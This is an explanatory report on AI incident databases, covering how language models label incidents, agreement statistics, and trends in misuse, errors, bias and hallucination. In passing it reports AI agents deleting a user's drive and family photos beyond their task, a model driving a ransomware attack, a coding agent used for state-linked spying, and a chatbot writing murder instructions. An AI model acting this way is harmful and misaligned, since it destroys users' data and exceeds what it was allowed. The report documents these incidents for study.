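In June 2025, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) replaced its 0-to-10 severity scale with a 1-to-5 scale, tightened the definitions and reclassified every incident. A two-point error is half the range of the new scale, compared with a fifth of the old one, so the 20% figure can't be applied to current ratings.

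### Ten incidents, two reviewers, eight models

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. The team chose ten AIID incidents, one from each of the seven MIT domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the raw reports and classified each incident. They followed the same instructions as the models and used no outside knowledge. Then they discussed their disagreements and agreed on labels, which became the answer key for the models.

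The eight models were four versions of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), two Google models (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.2. The Tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time. Reviewers and models applied five taxonomies: harm severity, risk level under the EU's AI Act (from minimal to unacceptable), and the MIT causal, domain and subdomain schemes.

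The team measured how often two raters chose exactly the same label. For severity and EU risk level, which have ordered categories, it also used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Before their discussion, the two reviewers had a kappa of only 0.31 on severity, usually called "fair" agreement, and 0.56 on EU risk level, usually called "moderate".

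### Kappa by hand

The formula is:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of levels on the scale. Oᵢⱼ is the share of incidents that one rater put at level i and the other at level j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater used each level. The weight wᵢⱼ makes a gap of three levels count nine times as much as a gap of one. The (k − 1)² in the numerator and denominator cancels, so the fraction equals the average squared gap between the two raters divided by the average squared gap expected by chance.

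Suppose two reviewers rate the severity of four incidents:

| Incident | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The observed average is 2/4 = 0.5. The chance average comes from pairing each of A's ratings with each of B's, which gives 16 pairs. Each of A's two 1s contributes 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, the 2 contributes 2, and the 4 contributes 18. The total is 32, so the chance average is 32/16 = 2, and kappa is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

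Suppose B had instead given the fourth incident a 1. The reviewers still match exactly on two of the four incidents, but the observed average rises to 10/4 = 2.5. The chance average happens to stay at 2, so changing one rating lowers kappa from a value that indicates good agreement to −0.25, which indicates agreement worse than chance.

Kappa can also be low when raters mostly agree. Suppose two people each rate ten incidents, giving one incident a 2 and the rest a 1. If they choose different incidents for the 2, they match on eight out of ten and still score −0.11. Few incidents cause every type of harm, so most severity ratings in the pilot were probably 1s. The reviewers may therefore have agreed more often than 0.31 suggests, though 0.31 is still a low standard for judging a model.

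### How the models compared

| Taxonomy | Ratings compared | Models' results with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several models met or beat the reviewers' 0.31 |
| EU risk level | 10 | Well below the reviewers' 0.56; four of the eight models scored below zero |
| Causal | 30 | All eight models beat the reviewers |
| Domain | 10 | Most models were close to the reviewers; Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above |
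| Subdomain | 10 | The models that fell short did so by about one incident |

The test used ten incidents, so relabelling one changes an exact-match score by ten percentage points. If a model matched the consensus on eight of the ten, its true rate could be from about 49% to 94% (a 95% confidence interval). The 100 severity ratings cover the same ten incidents, with ten ratings each, so misunderstanding one incident could affect ten ratings. The test did not include the three harm categories that the Tracker has since added to the scale.

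To improve the EU results, the team then had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasons for their ratings and propose five clarifications to the instructions. The team tested these one at a time and all together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on every taxonomy. But the clarifications came from mistakes on the same ten incidents the team used to measure the improvement, so the result may not hold for other incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for a fairer check.

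A model could also beat the reviewers' baseline without being better than either reviewer. The team compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the reviewers' consensus. Discussion probably removed some of the reviewers' mistakes, making the consensus easier to match than one reviewer's labels.

Some of the ranking among models may be due to chance. Haiku 4.5 was one of the three strongest models on severity but the least consistent overall. It gave the same answer on repeated runs only 69% of the time on average, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6. Consistent labels make trends easier to follow, but they can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

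The EU labels have changed considerably between versions of the Tracker. In an earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classed 35% of incidents as high risk. That version had about 1,200 incidents, since 426 of them made up 35% of the total. The Initiative's *Incident Overview* now gives 26%, and the Tracker covers 1,600 incidents. Both percentages work out at roughly 420 incidents, so the growth of the database could explain the fall only if almost none of the 400 or so new incidents were high risk. More likely, the Initiative relabelled many old ones.

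The *Incident Overview* states that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other, and refers to a forthcoming article. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states on the Tracker's main page that a systematic validation study is not yet complete. The pilot supports the claim of comparable agreement for its ten incidents, but they are too few to support it for the whole database.

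### Evidence from other labelling projects

Human labels would not settle every dispute. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people code 1,331 incidents involving children, mostly from AIM, and measured their agreement on 150 of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. By convention, firm conclusions need more than 0.80. The line between improper and malicious use was one of the hardest to draw, which matters for any count of misuse.

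The earliest of these tests used GPT-4, a much older model. In *Advancing AI Incidents Classification*, Chen, Do and colleagues (2025) gave it 17 AIID incidents and tried three kinds of prompt: plain instructions, instructions with two worked examples that included reasons, and a version in which it played three experts who voted. The worked examples brought its harm labels closer to the human team's.

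Two experts then scored a mix of human and GPT-4 classifications from 1 to 10 without knowing which were which. GPT-4 averaged 7.73 on 11 incidents and the humans averaged 7.17 on nine. The two sets of incidents differed, so GPT-4 may have had easier cases. The scores covered details such as location as well as harm. The experts noticed typing errors and wrong places in the human work. The answer key was also debatable. Chen and colleagues marked GPT-4 wrong for putting Stanford University in "Stanford" instead of Palo Alto, although Stanford is the university's postal address.

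None of these tests gives an error rate for each MIT category, which readers of the Tracker's charts would need. Such rates can vary widely between categories. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models label 6,639 incidents, nearly all from software-security databases. They then used human checks to estimate each category's precision, the share of its labels that are correct. Precision ranged from 93% down to 13%, with the lowest figure for a narrow class of attacks that the models confused with similar ones.

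Lambros and Wilson also estimated recall, the share of true cases that the models found. Multiplying a category's count by its precision and dividing by its recall gives a corrected count. For example, if a category has 100 labels, 80% precision and 50% recall, about 160 incidents belong in it. Their statistical model also carries the uncertainty in both figures through to the corrected count. Their precision checks included none of their 342 news-based records, the ones most like AIID's, so their rates can't be used to correct the Tracker.

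### When the method changes the result

The choice of dataset and categories can affect the results more than labelling errors do. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) puts 49.7% of incidents under system safety and physical harm. On the AI Incident Database's own site, the MIT labels put 261 of 988 incidents (26%) under system failures.

These figures do not contradict each other. The study used 3,494 AIM records from January 2014 to October 2024, before the OECD adopted its current classification procedure. Its 49.7% is the sum of two categories, "AI system safety and reliability" (29.1%) and "physical and psychological harms" (20.6%). Only the safety category resembles the MIT domain, so the closest comparison is 29% with 26%. Even that comparison is rough, because the study has no category for misuse, so its scams and deepfakes must be counted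 under other categories.

The study's main method was topic modelling, in which software groups texts by the words that tend to occur together and researchers name the groups. These topics are separate from the harm categories behind the 49.7%, and they vary with the modelling technique. One technique put 29.6% of the records in a broad topic of algorithmic bias and general AI news. Another split up most of that topic, and the largest topic it produced was deepfakes, at 11.9%. The share of records about self-driving cars stayed between 5.5% and 5.9%, probably because stories about them have a distinctive vocabulary.

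The study's yearly counts also conflict with its totals. It gives 892 incidents for 2023 and 198 for 2024 up to October, but 2,206 for the whole period after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. For these figures to add up, December 2022 alone would need more than 1,100 incidents. The percentages may still be right, but they are weak evidence against any other database's figures.

### Which differences are too large to be labelling errors

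The table shows how many labels would have to be wrong to reverse a ranking based on the 988 incidents on AIID's site, assuming that every error runs in the same direction.

| Order in the labels | Incidents | Wrong labels needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse above system failures | 283 and 261 | 12 (4% of misuse labels) |
| System failures above discrimination and toxicity | 261 and 219 | 22 (8% of system-failure labels) |
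| Discrimination and toxicity above misinformation | 219 and 109 | 56 (26% of discrimination and toxicity labels) |
| Misuse above misinformation | 283 and 109 | 88 (31% of misuse labels) |
| Post-deployment above pre-deployment | 958 and 22 | 469 (49% of post-deployment labels) |

Labeling errors could change the order of the top three domains. Misuse outranks system failures by only 12 incidents on these labels. An error rate of 4% or 8% is well within the range consistent with the pilot results, and a slightly different prompt could produce it.

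It is much harder to explain by labeling error why each of those three domains has more incidents than misinformation. At least a quarter of the larger domain's labels would have to be wrong, nearly all of those mislabeled incidents would have to belong under misinformation, and hardly any misinformation labels could be wrong. The gap between incidents before and after deployment is even larger, and the Tracker's later versions also place only 2% of incidents before deployment.

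A change of definition could nearly close the gap between misuse and misinformation, even though labelling error could not. The misuse total includes 84 incidents of disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. If the MIT scheme counted those as misinformation, misuse would fall to 199 and misinformation would rise to 193.

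## Which types of harm dominate the AI Incident Database?

Misuse is now by far the largest type of harm in AIID, and most of it is fraud. Errors come next, followed by discrimination and toxic content, then false information. The table shows the distribution by MIT domain at two points in time. The older labels are on the AI Incident Database site. The newer ones come from the Tracker's data of 10 June 2026, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used to study severity.

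| MIT domain | AIID site (988 incidents) | Share | Tracker, 10 June 2026 (1,498 incidents) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% | 567 | 38% |
| 7. System safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% | 314 | 21% |
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% | 243 | 16% |
| 3. Misinformation | 109 | 11% | 196 | 13% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 76 | 8% | 112 | 7% |
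| 5 and 6 together | 40 | 4% | 66 | 4% |

In the newer data, domain 5 (human-computer interaction) has 42 incidents and domain 6 (socioeconomic and environmental harms) has 24.

The labels on the AIID page are undated, but they probably come from about spring 2025, when Mylius first ran his tool over the whole database. AIID has grown a great deal since then. The highest incident number on its home page in mid-November 2026 was 1,828, so even the June figures leave out roughly 300 incidents.

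If 12 of the incidents labelled as misuse in the older data were really system failures, system failures would outnumber misuse. In the newer data, 127 incidents, or 22% of all those labelled as misuse, would have to be wrong in the same way. The newer total is 510 incidents higher, with misuse accounting for 284 of the increase and system failures for 53. These increases don't come only from new incidents, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative has also relabelled old ones.

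Shares for the whole database also combine recent incidents with those from before image and voice generators were widely available. In an intermediate version of the Tracker, which covered about 1,200 incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classified 35% of all incidents as misuse, compared with 57% of those from 2025.

AIID's editor, Atherton, sorts each batch of new incidents into themes by hand, which provides a check that does not depend on a language model. Of the 257 incidents that AIID added from February to July 2026, Atherton grouped 49 as scams and consumer fraud, 41 as political misinformation and influence operations, and 23 as synthetic sexual abuse, which together make up 44% of the additions. These three groups match domain 4 only loosely, since the political group includes a case in which the chatbot Grok wrongly called a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake,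 and other groups contain cyberattacks. The counts also depend on where Atherton searched, as 14 of the 25 political incidents in the batch from May to July came from the search through the Kosovo press.

### Subdomains, intent and main cause

Five subdomains hold three quarters of the 988 incidents on AIID's site.

| Subdomain | Incidents | Share of 988 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 25.6% |
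| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 19.5% |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 115 | 11.6% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 105 | 10.6% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 | 8.5% |
| All others | 238 | 24.1% |

Misuse is the largest domain, but errors (7.3) are the largest subdomain here because they make up nearly all of domain 7, while misuse is split mainly between fraud and influence campaigns. Fraud has since overtaken errors. In the intermediate version of the Tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 329 incidents of fraud (4.3), compared with about 270 in all of domain 7, or 22% of the total.

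Some subdomains are nearly empty. Subtracting the figures in the two tables leaves six incidents for cyberattacks and weapons (4.2), four for pollution of the information ecosystem (3.2), and eight for everything in domain 7 apart from 7.3. That last group would include any incident in which an AI system pursued its own goals against its users' wishes. Domain 6 has almost as few incidents. In an earlier version of the Tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found no more than three in any year.

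The model labelled 560 of the 988 incidents unintentional (57%), 416 intentional (42%) and 12 unclear. It classified AI as the main cause of 699 (71%), a human as the main cause of 281 (28%) and something else as the main cause of 8. Only 283 incidents are in the misuse domain, so at least 133 of the intentional ones must fall in other domains. In some of those, a company may have knowingly deployed a biased or intrusive system.

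As misuse has grown, the share of incidents that are intentional and the share with a human as the main cause have both risen, increasing every year from 2021 to 2025 according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's timeline. The initiative now classifies about half of all incidents as intentional. This does not mean that AI systems have become more reliable, because more scams can raise the intentional share even if cars and chatbots fail as often as before.

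### How many incidents a year?

AIID recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly number had stayed below 100 until 2022.

The news site TechRound gives a lower figure for 2025. It cites an analysis by Cybernews, a cybersecurity publication, which counted 346 AIID entries for the year. The most likely reason for the difference is timing. Stanford HAI notes that AIID's totals keep changing, even for past years, and Cybernews had finished its count by 21 January 2026.

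AIID's lists show how quickly 16 more incidents could have appeared. Incident 1344 concerns an event of 15 January 2026, so the editors must have assigned its number on or after that day. They assigned 17 more numbers by the end of the month, and Atherton's list dates 11 of those incidents to 2025, including sexualised deepfakes of school students in Iowa in March and a facial recognition error by US immigration officers in October. The February batch added several more from 2025. Both counts were therefore correct when they were made but soon went out of date.

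The figure of 362 is also out of date. According to Atherton's list, the editors added at least 37 incidents dated 2025 between May and July 2026, so the 2025 total is now probably around 400. The rise from 2024 may be larger or smaller than 55%, depending on how many 2024 incidents the editors have also added. Counts for recent years are always somewhat low when a report first comes out.

Additions to the AIID have also sped up. Its editors assigned 108 new incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April, 148 from May to July, and about 210 from the end of July to mid-November. These figures count what the editors added in each period, including events from as far back as 2020.

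### Did half of the 2025 incidents involve deepfakes?

Cybernews found deepfakes in 179 of its 346 incidents, or 52%. It also counted 132 cases of fraud, 107 of which used deepfakes and so appear in both totals.

Two sources describe the 179 incidents differently. TechRound describes them as incidents with fake audio, video or images, while Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* describes them as impersonation by synthetic voice, video or image. An invented video of the robbery at the Louvre would count under the first description but arguably not under the second, because it might not impersonate anyone.

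The incident titles support the figure if the broader description is used. Of the 108 incidents in Atherton's list for November 2025 to January 2026, 82 have dates in 2025. The titles of 41 of these clearly describe fake or manipulated audio, video or images, and two more are borderline, so the share is 50% to 52%. This is very close to Cybernews's result, although the 82 are not a random sample of the year and a title can leave out a deepfake that the reports mention. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

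The claim accurately describes AIID, but it is based on the number of entries, not the number of victims or the size of losses. It therefore does not show that half of all harm from AI in 2025 came from deepfakes.

### From cars and cameras to deepfakes

In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reports for TIME magazine that self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in AIID before 2023. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those three combined. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, more than any other type.

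Better and more accessible tools are part of the explanation. A criminal can now cheaply make a passable video of a finance minister, then reuse the script with a different minister in another country. Atherton calls deepfake fraud "a default business model". Fraud also recurs more readily than most accidents because scammers try to repeat their successes, whereas manufacturers try to prevent further crashes.

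Some of the shift comes from how AIID assigns incident numbers. For scams that use local celebrities, it usually assigns one number to each person impersonated. From February to April 2026, Atherton added separate incidents for four Croatian public figures, among them the footballer Luka Modrić, whose likenesses had appeared in fake videos between 2023 and October 2024. Other incidents cover far more material under one number. Incident 1329 covers a late December 2025 update to Grok that let users sexualise photographs of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour. Incident counts can therefore overstate one form of deepfake abuse and understate another.

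Other harms can become more common even as misuse takes a larger share of incidents. Booth reports that AIID's total grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Since there were 233 incidents in 2024, that implies about 104 in 2022. If 57% of the 362 incidents in 2025 were misuse, that is about 206, and an eightfold rise implies about 26 in 2022. By this rough calculation, incidents other than misuse rose from about 78 in 2022 to about 156 in 2025.

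| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | about 26 (25%) | about 206 (57%) | eightfold |
| Everything else | about 78 (75%) | about 156 (43%) | doubled |
| Total | about 104 | 362 | three and a half times |

In these figures, the combined share of all the other types fell by almost half while their incident count doubled. The inputs come from different versions of the data, so the table is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, a type's share can fall while its count rises. Incidents totaled 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, so a type's share would have to fall by more than 36%, for example from 25% to below 16%, before its count fell.

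### Misuse

The typical case is a scam that impersonates a well-known person. A fake video shows a politician, doctor or celebrity recommending an investment or a cure, a social network runs it as an advertisement, and people who respond send money. In Incident 1285, a British widow reportedly lost about £500,000 in a romance scam after someone used deepfakes to pose as the actor Jason Momoa.

Such cases vary widely in scale, but each counts as one incident. Incident 1256 covers 5,000 Swedish investors who lost 500 million kronor to deepfake advertisements. In Incident 1478, scammers used an AI-generated image of a family's missing dog to ask for a vet's fee.

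Fraud makes up most of the category. Its share of misuse incidents was 68% under AIID's older labels and 77% in the intermediate version of the Tracker. The rest of the category is mainly political manipulation, such as fake videos of voters at airports, flying home to Kosovo for an election. The category also includes sexual deepfakes when the model classifies them under 4.3.

Cyberattacks have so far been rare in the data. In January 2026 Mylius told Booth that he expected many more very soon, with large financial losses. AIID has since added several, including Incident 1578, in which a language model reportedly drove a ransomware attack on a company's live database. It also includes Incident 1263, a spying campaign in which an operator linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025.

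The records contain little information about which tools people misuse. Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Victims who see an advertisement on Facebook can't tell what software produced it, so the reports name Facebook's owner, Meta. Most of the 346 incidents in Cybernews's analysis also had no named tool. Among those that did, ChatGPT appeared in 35, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. These counts don't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous than, for example, a voice cloner that no article identifies. Many of the 35 ChatGPT cases did not involve misuse, including a German copyright dispute over song lyrics.

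Misuse is rising by every available measure: the number of incidents, its share of all incidents, and its share of each recent year's incidents. Its exact rate of growth is much less certain.

### Errors

In a typical error, nobody intends harm and the system does the wrong thing in ordinary use. In January 2026, a navigation system reportedly directed a double-decker bus in Spokane, Washington, towards a low bridge, and the crash injured seven people (Incident 1367). A month earlier, a surveillance system at a Florida school reportedly mistook a clarinet for a gun and set off a lockdown (Incident 1312).

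Lack of capability or robustness (subdomain 7.3 of the MIT risk taxonomy) accounted for 26% of the incidents on AIID's site. The share for all of domain 7, which covers AI system safety, failures and limitations, had fallen to 21% by June 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that subdomain 7.3's share of incidents decreased between 2021 and 2025.

It is harder to tell whether the yearly number of errors also fell. The total for domain 7 rose from 261 to 314 between the two sets of labels, but a running total nearly always grows. AIID as a whole grew about three and a half times between 2022 and 2025, so the yearly count of errors would have fallen only if their share had dropped by more than two thirds. The published figures show no sign of a drop that steep.

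The kinds of error have changed. Robotaxis still appear regularly, and at least six of the incidents added from May to July 2026 involve Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. One of its cars reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and another drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. As with fraud, a single incident number may cover many events. Incident 1300, for example, covers at least 19 times that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses.

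Software agents are a newer source of harm. From February to April 2026, Atherton counted seven failures of agents or workflow tools, including the PocketOS deletion. Google's Antigravity reportedly erased a user's whole D: drive while trying to clear a cache, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. These agents had permission to delete files, so a misunderstanding could destroy data instead of just producing a bad answer, as it would with a chatbot.

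### Bias

Typically, a system treats one group worse than another or works less well for that group. Incident 1305, from December 2025, concerns a facial recognition system in the United Kingdom that reportedly produced more false matches for Black and Asian people. Identifying this kind of harm usually requires comparing results across many people, so an incident often starts with a test, an audit or a lawsuit rather than a single victim.

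An exact share for bias is not available, but figures on AIID's site put it between 135 and 199 of the 988 incidents, or 14% to 20%. Bias here combines unfair discrimination (1.1), which has 115 incidents, and unequal performance (1.3). Unequal performance shares the remaining 104 incidents in domain 1 with toxic content (1.2). Neither can have more than 84, because neither is among the five largest subdomains, so unequal performance must have between 20 and 84.

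Domain 1's share of incidents had fallen from 22% to 16% by June 2026, which understates the decline in bias. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that unfair discrimination had shrunk as a proportion of the domain since 2020, while toxic content had grown.

Booth reports that the number of discrimination incidents also fell in 2025. That may be true, but his latest totals ran only to October, and editors have since added dozens of incidents from that year. Atherton's groupings for 2026 have no category for bias. The closest covers policing, civil rights and decisions by public bodies, with 15 of the 257 incidents added from February to July. Several are wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition matches, which a coder could file as either bias or error. Atherton placed at least one allegation of unequal treatment with the economic harms instead. In that case, Incident 1584, Meta's AI-assisted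 layoffs allegedly selected a disproportionate number of employees on protected leave.

None of this is good evidence that AI systems discriminate less than they used to. A company can use a biased hiring tool for years and account for at most one incident in the database, while a single fraud network can account for dozens.

### Hallucination

Fabricated citations in court filings are the most familiar example of false AI output, and Mata v. Avianca was an early case. False output can also hurt people who never used the system. In December 2025, Google's AI-generated search summary reportedly linked a Canadian musician to sexual offences he had not committed, and a venue cancelled his concert (Incident 1316).

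The label closest to hallucination is false or misleading information (3.1), with 105 incidents, or 11% of the total on AIID's site. Domain 3 as a whole had reached 13% by June 2026. Both figures could overstate or understate the share of hallucinations, because 3.1 also covers systems that merely spread falsehoods, and the model may have classified some hallucinations under errors or overreliance.

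Atherton's groupings give a similar figure. Of the 257 incidents added from February to July 2026, 29 (again 11%) are in the group for failures in legal, policy, journalistic and other formal records. Besides lawyers' briefs, the group includes South Africa's draft national AI policy, which reportedly cited references that did not exist, and a story by the technology site Ars Technica that presented generated text as quotations from a real person. Not every entry is a hallucination. For example, two Australian newspapers removed an opinion article after learning that its author had used Microsoft's Copilot without disclosing it.

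It is unclear whether subdomain 3.1's share of incidents is rising or falling. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's timeline listed it among the subdomains whose share had clearly risen each year since 2022, but the current version mentions only fraud. Booth reports that misinformation incidents decreased in 2025, which would explain the change in wording. However, at least seven of the 19 formal-record incidents added from May to July 2026 date from 2025, most of them court cases. Judges may take months to sanction a lawyer, so the count for 2025 was bound to look low in January 2026.

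### Are the commonest harms the most severe?

For each incident in the Tracker's June 2026 data, the model rates the severity of ten kinds of harm. It gives separate ratings for harm the incident caused directly, harm it caused indirectly, and harm the model inferred from the description. A 2018 aircraft incident, for example, has a 4 for direct physical harm to passengers and crew and a 1 (negligible) for malicious content.

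Giudici and colleagues summarise these ratings with two measures. The first, AIH, rises as more incidents receive high ratings. The second adapts the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to show how unevenly incidents are spread over the five severity levels.

| Harm | AIH, direct harm | Gini index (all three pathways) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 |
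| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 0.387 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 0.420 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Property | 0.260 | 0.450 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |

The two columns run in almost exactly opposite directions. Giudici and colleagues conclude from the Gini index that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democratic harms may deserve a closer look when people set priorities. They also warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity. The formula shows how important that warning is:

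R = (1 / 2dn²) Σᵢ Σⱼ √( Σₛ (aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)² / āₛ² )

Here n is the number of severity levels (5) and d the number of pathways (3). The term aᵢₛ is the number of incidents at level i in pathway s, and āₛ is the average number per level in that pathway. If incidents were spread evenly over the levels, all the differences would be zero and so would R.

If every incident had the same rating, the full level would differ from each of the four empty ones by 5ā in each pathway, so each such pair would contribute √(25 + 25 + 25) ≈ 8.66. The double sum counts eight of these pairs, which gives 69.3, and dividing by 2 × 3 × 25 = 150 gives R ≈ 0.462. Environmental harm ranks first, at 0.461, because nearly all incidents are rated "negligible" for it. In an earlier version of the Tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found only one incident with a direct environmental rating above 1.

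AIH is easier to interpret but has a related weakness. It covers all 1,498 incidents, including the many that involved no harm of the type being scored, so a low score may only mean that the harm is uncommon. Physical harm scores low because scams and fake citations don't injure anyone, even though a crash can kill people. Mylius also designed the scale for comparisons within a category, not between categories. The two expert reviewers in the Tracker's pilot agreed only fairly well on severity.

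The ratings show that extreme losses are rare in direct financial harm, the most common type. Giudici and colleagues report 1,166 incidents (78%) at level 1 for this type and only 10 at level 5. Even if all ten were misuse, they would be less than 2% of the 567 misuse incidents. Financial harm moves from fourth place to first when the model infers it from the description, perhaps because many scam reports omit the amount lost.

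Misuse also makes up a growing proportion of the incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The number of such incidents almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, while the database as a whole grew by about half. But counting categories gives extra weight to fraud, because a deepfake scam can easily score in two categories, malicious content and financial loss, whereas a robotaxi that kills somebody may score in only one.

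Deaths appear more often in smaller categories. Cybernews called its 37 incidents with violent or unsafe content the most severe of 2025, although they made up only 11% of the total. They include the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, denies that the chatbot encouraged him. The category includes demonstrations as well as deaths, such as a test in which a user got the chatbot Nomi to write instructions for murder. Twenty of the 257 incidents that AIID added from February to July 2026 concerned the risks that chatbots pose to users and others. Domain 5, where the model classifies many such cases, has grown since 2022 but had only 42 incidents in June.

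The deadliest events may be rarer still. Incident 1492 is an American strike on a primary school in Iran in February 2026, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. The totals count it as one incident, the same as the missing dog. A proper comparison of the severity of misuse and errors would require severity ratings for each domain, restricted to incidents in which the harm in question occurred, and enough human checks to trust the highest ratings.

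## Do other news-based collections show the same mix?

The mix is only partly the same in other news-based collections. Like AIID, AIM has many deepfakes and scams and a shrinking share of entries about self-driving cars. Weapons, elections and jobs make up more of AIM than of AIID, partly because AIM records hazards as well as incidents. RiskNet, a much larger collection built mainly from Chinese news, has about 30 times AIID's share of cyberattacks and weapons, and at most about half AIID's share of unfair discrimination.

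### The OECD's 14 themes

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) groups the media reports collected by AIM into 14 themes, including synthetic media (deepfakes and other generated content), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It also tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Some themes receive a growing share, some receive a shrinking one, and others get bursts of coverage between quieter periods.

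The study's abstract gives no figures for the themes. According to press summaries, synthetic media accounts for more than 14% of reported incidents and self-driving vehicles for under 8%, down from nearly 18%. Stories about elections reportedly peaked at above 20%, and their share seems to rise and fall, as one would expect of events with fixed dates. A fake video of a candidate could fit under either elections or synthetic media, so the size of both themes depends partly on how such stories are classified.

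A theme's share can fall while its number of reported incidents rises. According to the same press summaries, reported incidents across all themes rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. If the two shares for vehicles apply to those years, vehicle incidents rose from about 16 a month to about 25, and their share fell only because other themes grew faster. Similarly, AIID's incidents other than misuse doubled while their share fell.

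### More harm stories, but a smaller share of AI news

An increase from 92 to 324 is a factor of 3.5, but the OECD notes on AIM's website that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". For both to be true, total AI news must have grown by an even larger factor. For example, if the press covered 4,000 AI events in one month, 100 of them involving harm, and 16,000 in a later month, 350 of them involving harm, the number of harm events would be 3.5 times as high, but their share would have fallen from 2.5% to 2.2%.

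AIM's count therefore depends heavily on how much the press writes about AI. A newspaper that had one technology reporter in 2022 and has five now will find more AI harms, even if harms haven't become more common. But people also use AI far more than they did in 2022, which should increase both harms and coverage. The ratio of harm stories to AI news can't separate these two explanations.

The falling share also doesn't show that AI has become safer, because it measures harm stories against all other AI news, including product launches, stock prices and summits, rather than against how often people use AI. A boom in investment news would lower the share even if the number of harms stayed the same.

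AIM has kept growing quickly. The OECD listed 17,629 incidents and hazards when the newest entry was from 14 September 2026 and 19,672 when the newest was from 6 December, an increase of about 25 a day, or 750 a month. The software examines about 1,000 AI events a day, so roughly one in 40 becomes an entry. When Mengesha and colleagues counted AIM's entries in spring 2026, 37% were hazards. If the same is true of the new entries, about 470 a month are incidents, well above the 2025 figure. Some of the increase could come from the OECD relabelling older records.

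### AIM's labels and AIID's

According to the OECD, AIM's search page offers nine types of harm, ten groups of affected stakeholders, 23 industries and ten principles that an AI system may have violated, such as fairness or safety. AIM has no label for misuse, error or bias, so comparing it with AIID requires matching topics by hand.

| Topic | Nearest MIT labels for AIID | Nearest AIM labels |
|---|---|---|
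| Scams | 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Harm: economic/property |
| Sexual deepfakes | 4.3, or 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Harm: psychological, reputational, human rights |
| Election manipulation | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Harm: public interest. Principle: democracy and human autonomy |
| Weapons | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Industry: government, security and defence |
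| Self-driving cars | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Industry: mobility and autonomous vehicles |
| Jobs | 6.2 Inequality and poorer jobs | Stakeholders: workers, trade unions |

The categories in every row match only loosely. AIM's "economic/property" label also covers a database that an AI agent deletes by mistake, and its defence label covers a ministry's leaked files as well as its drones.

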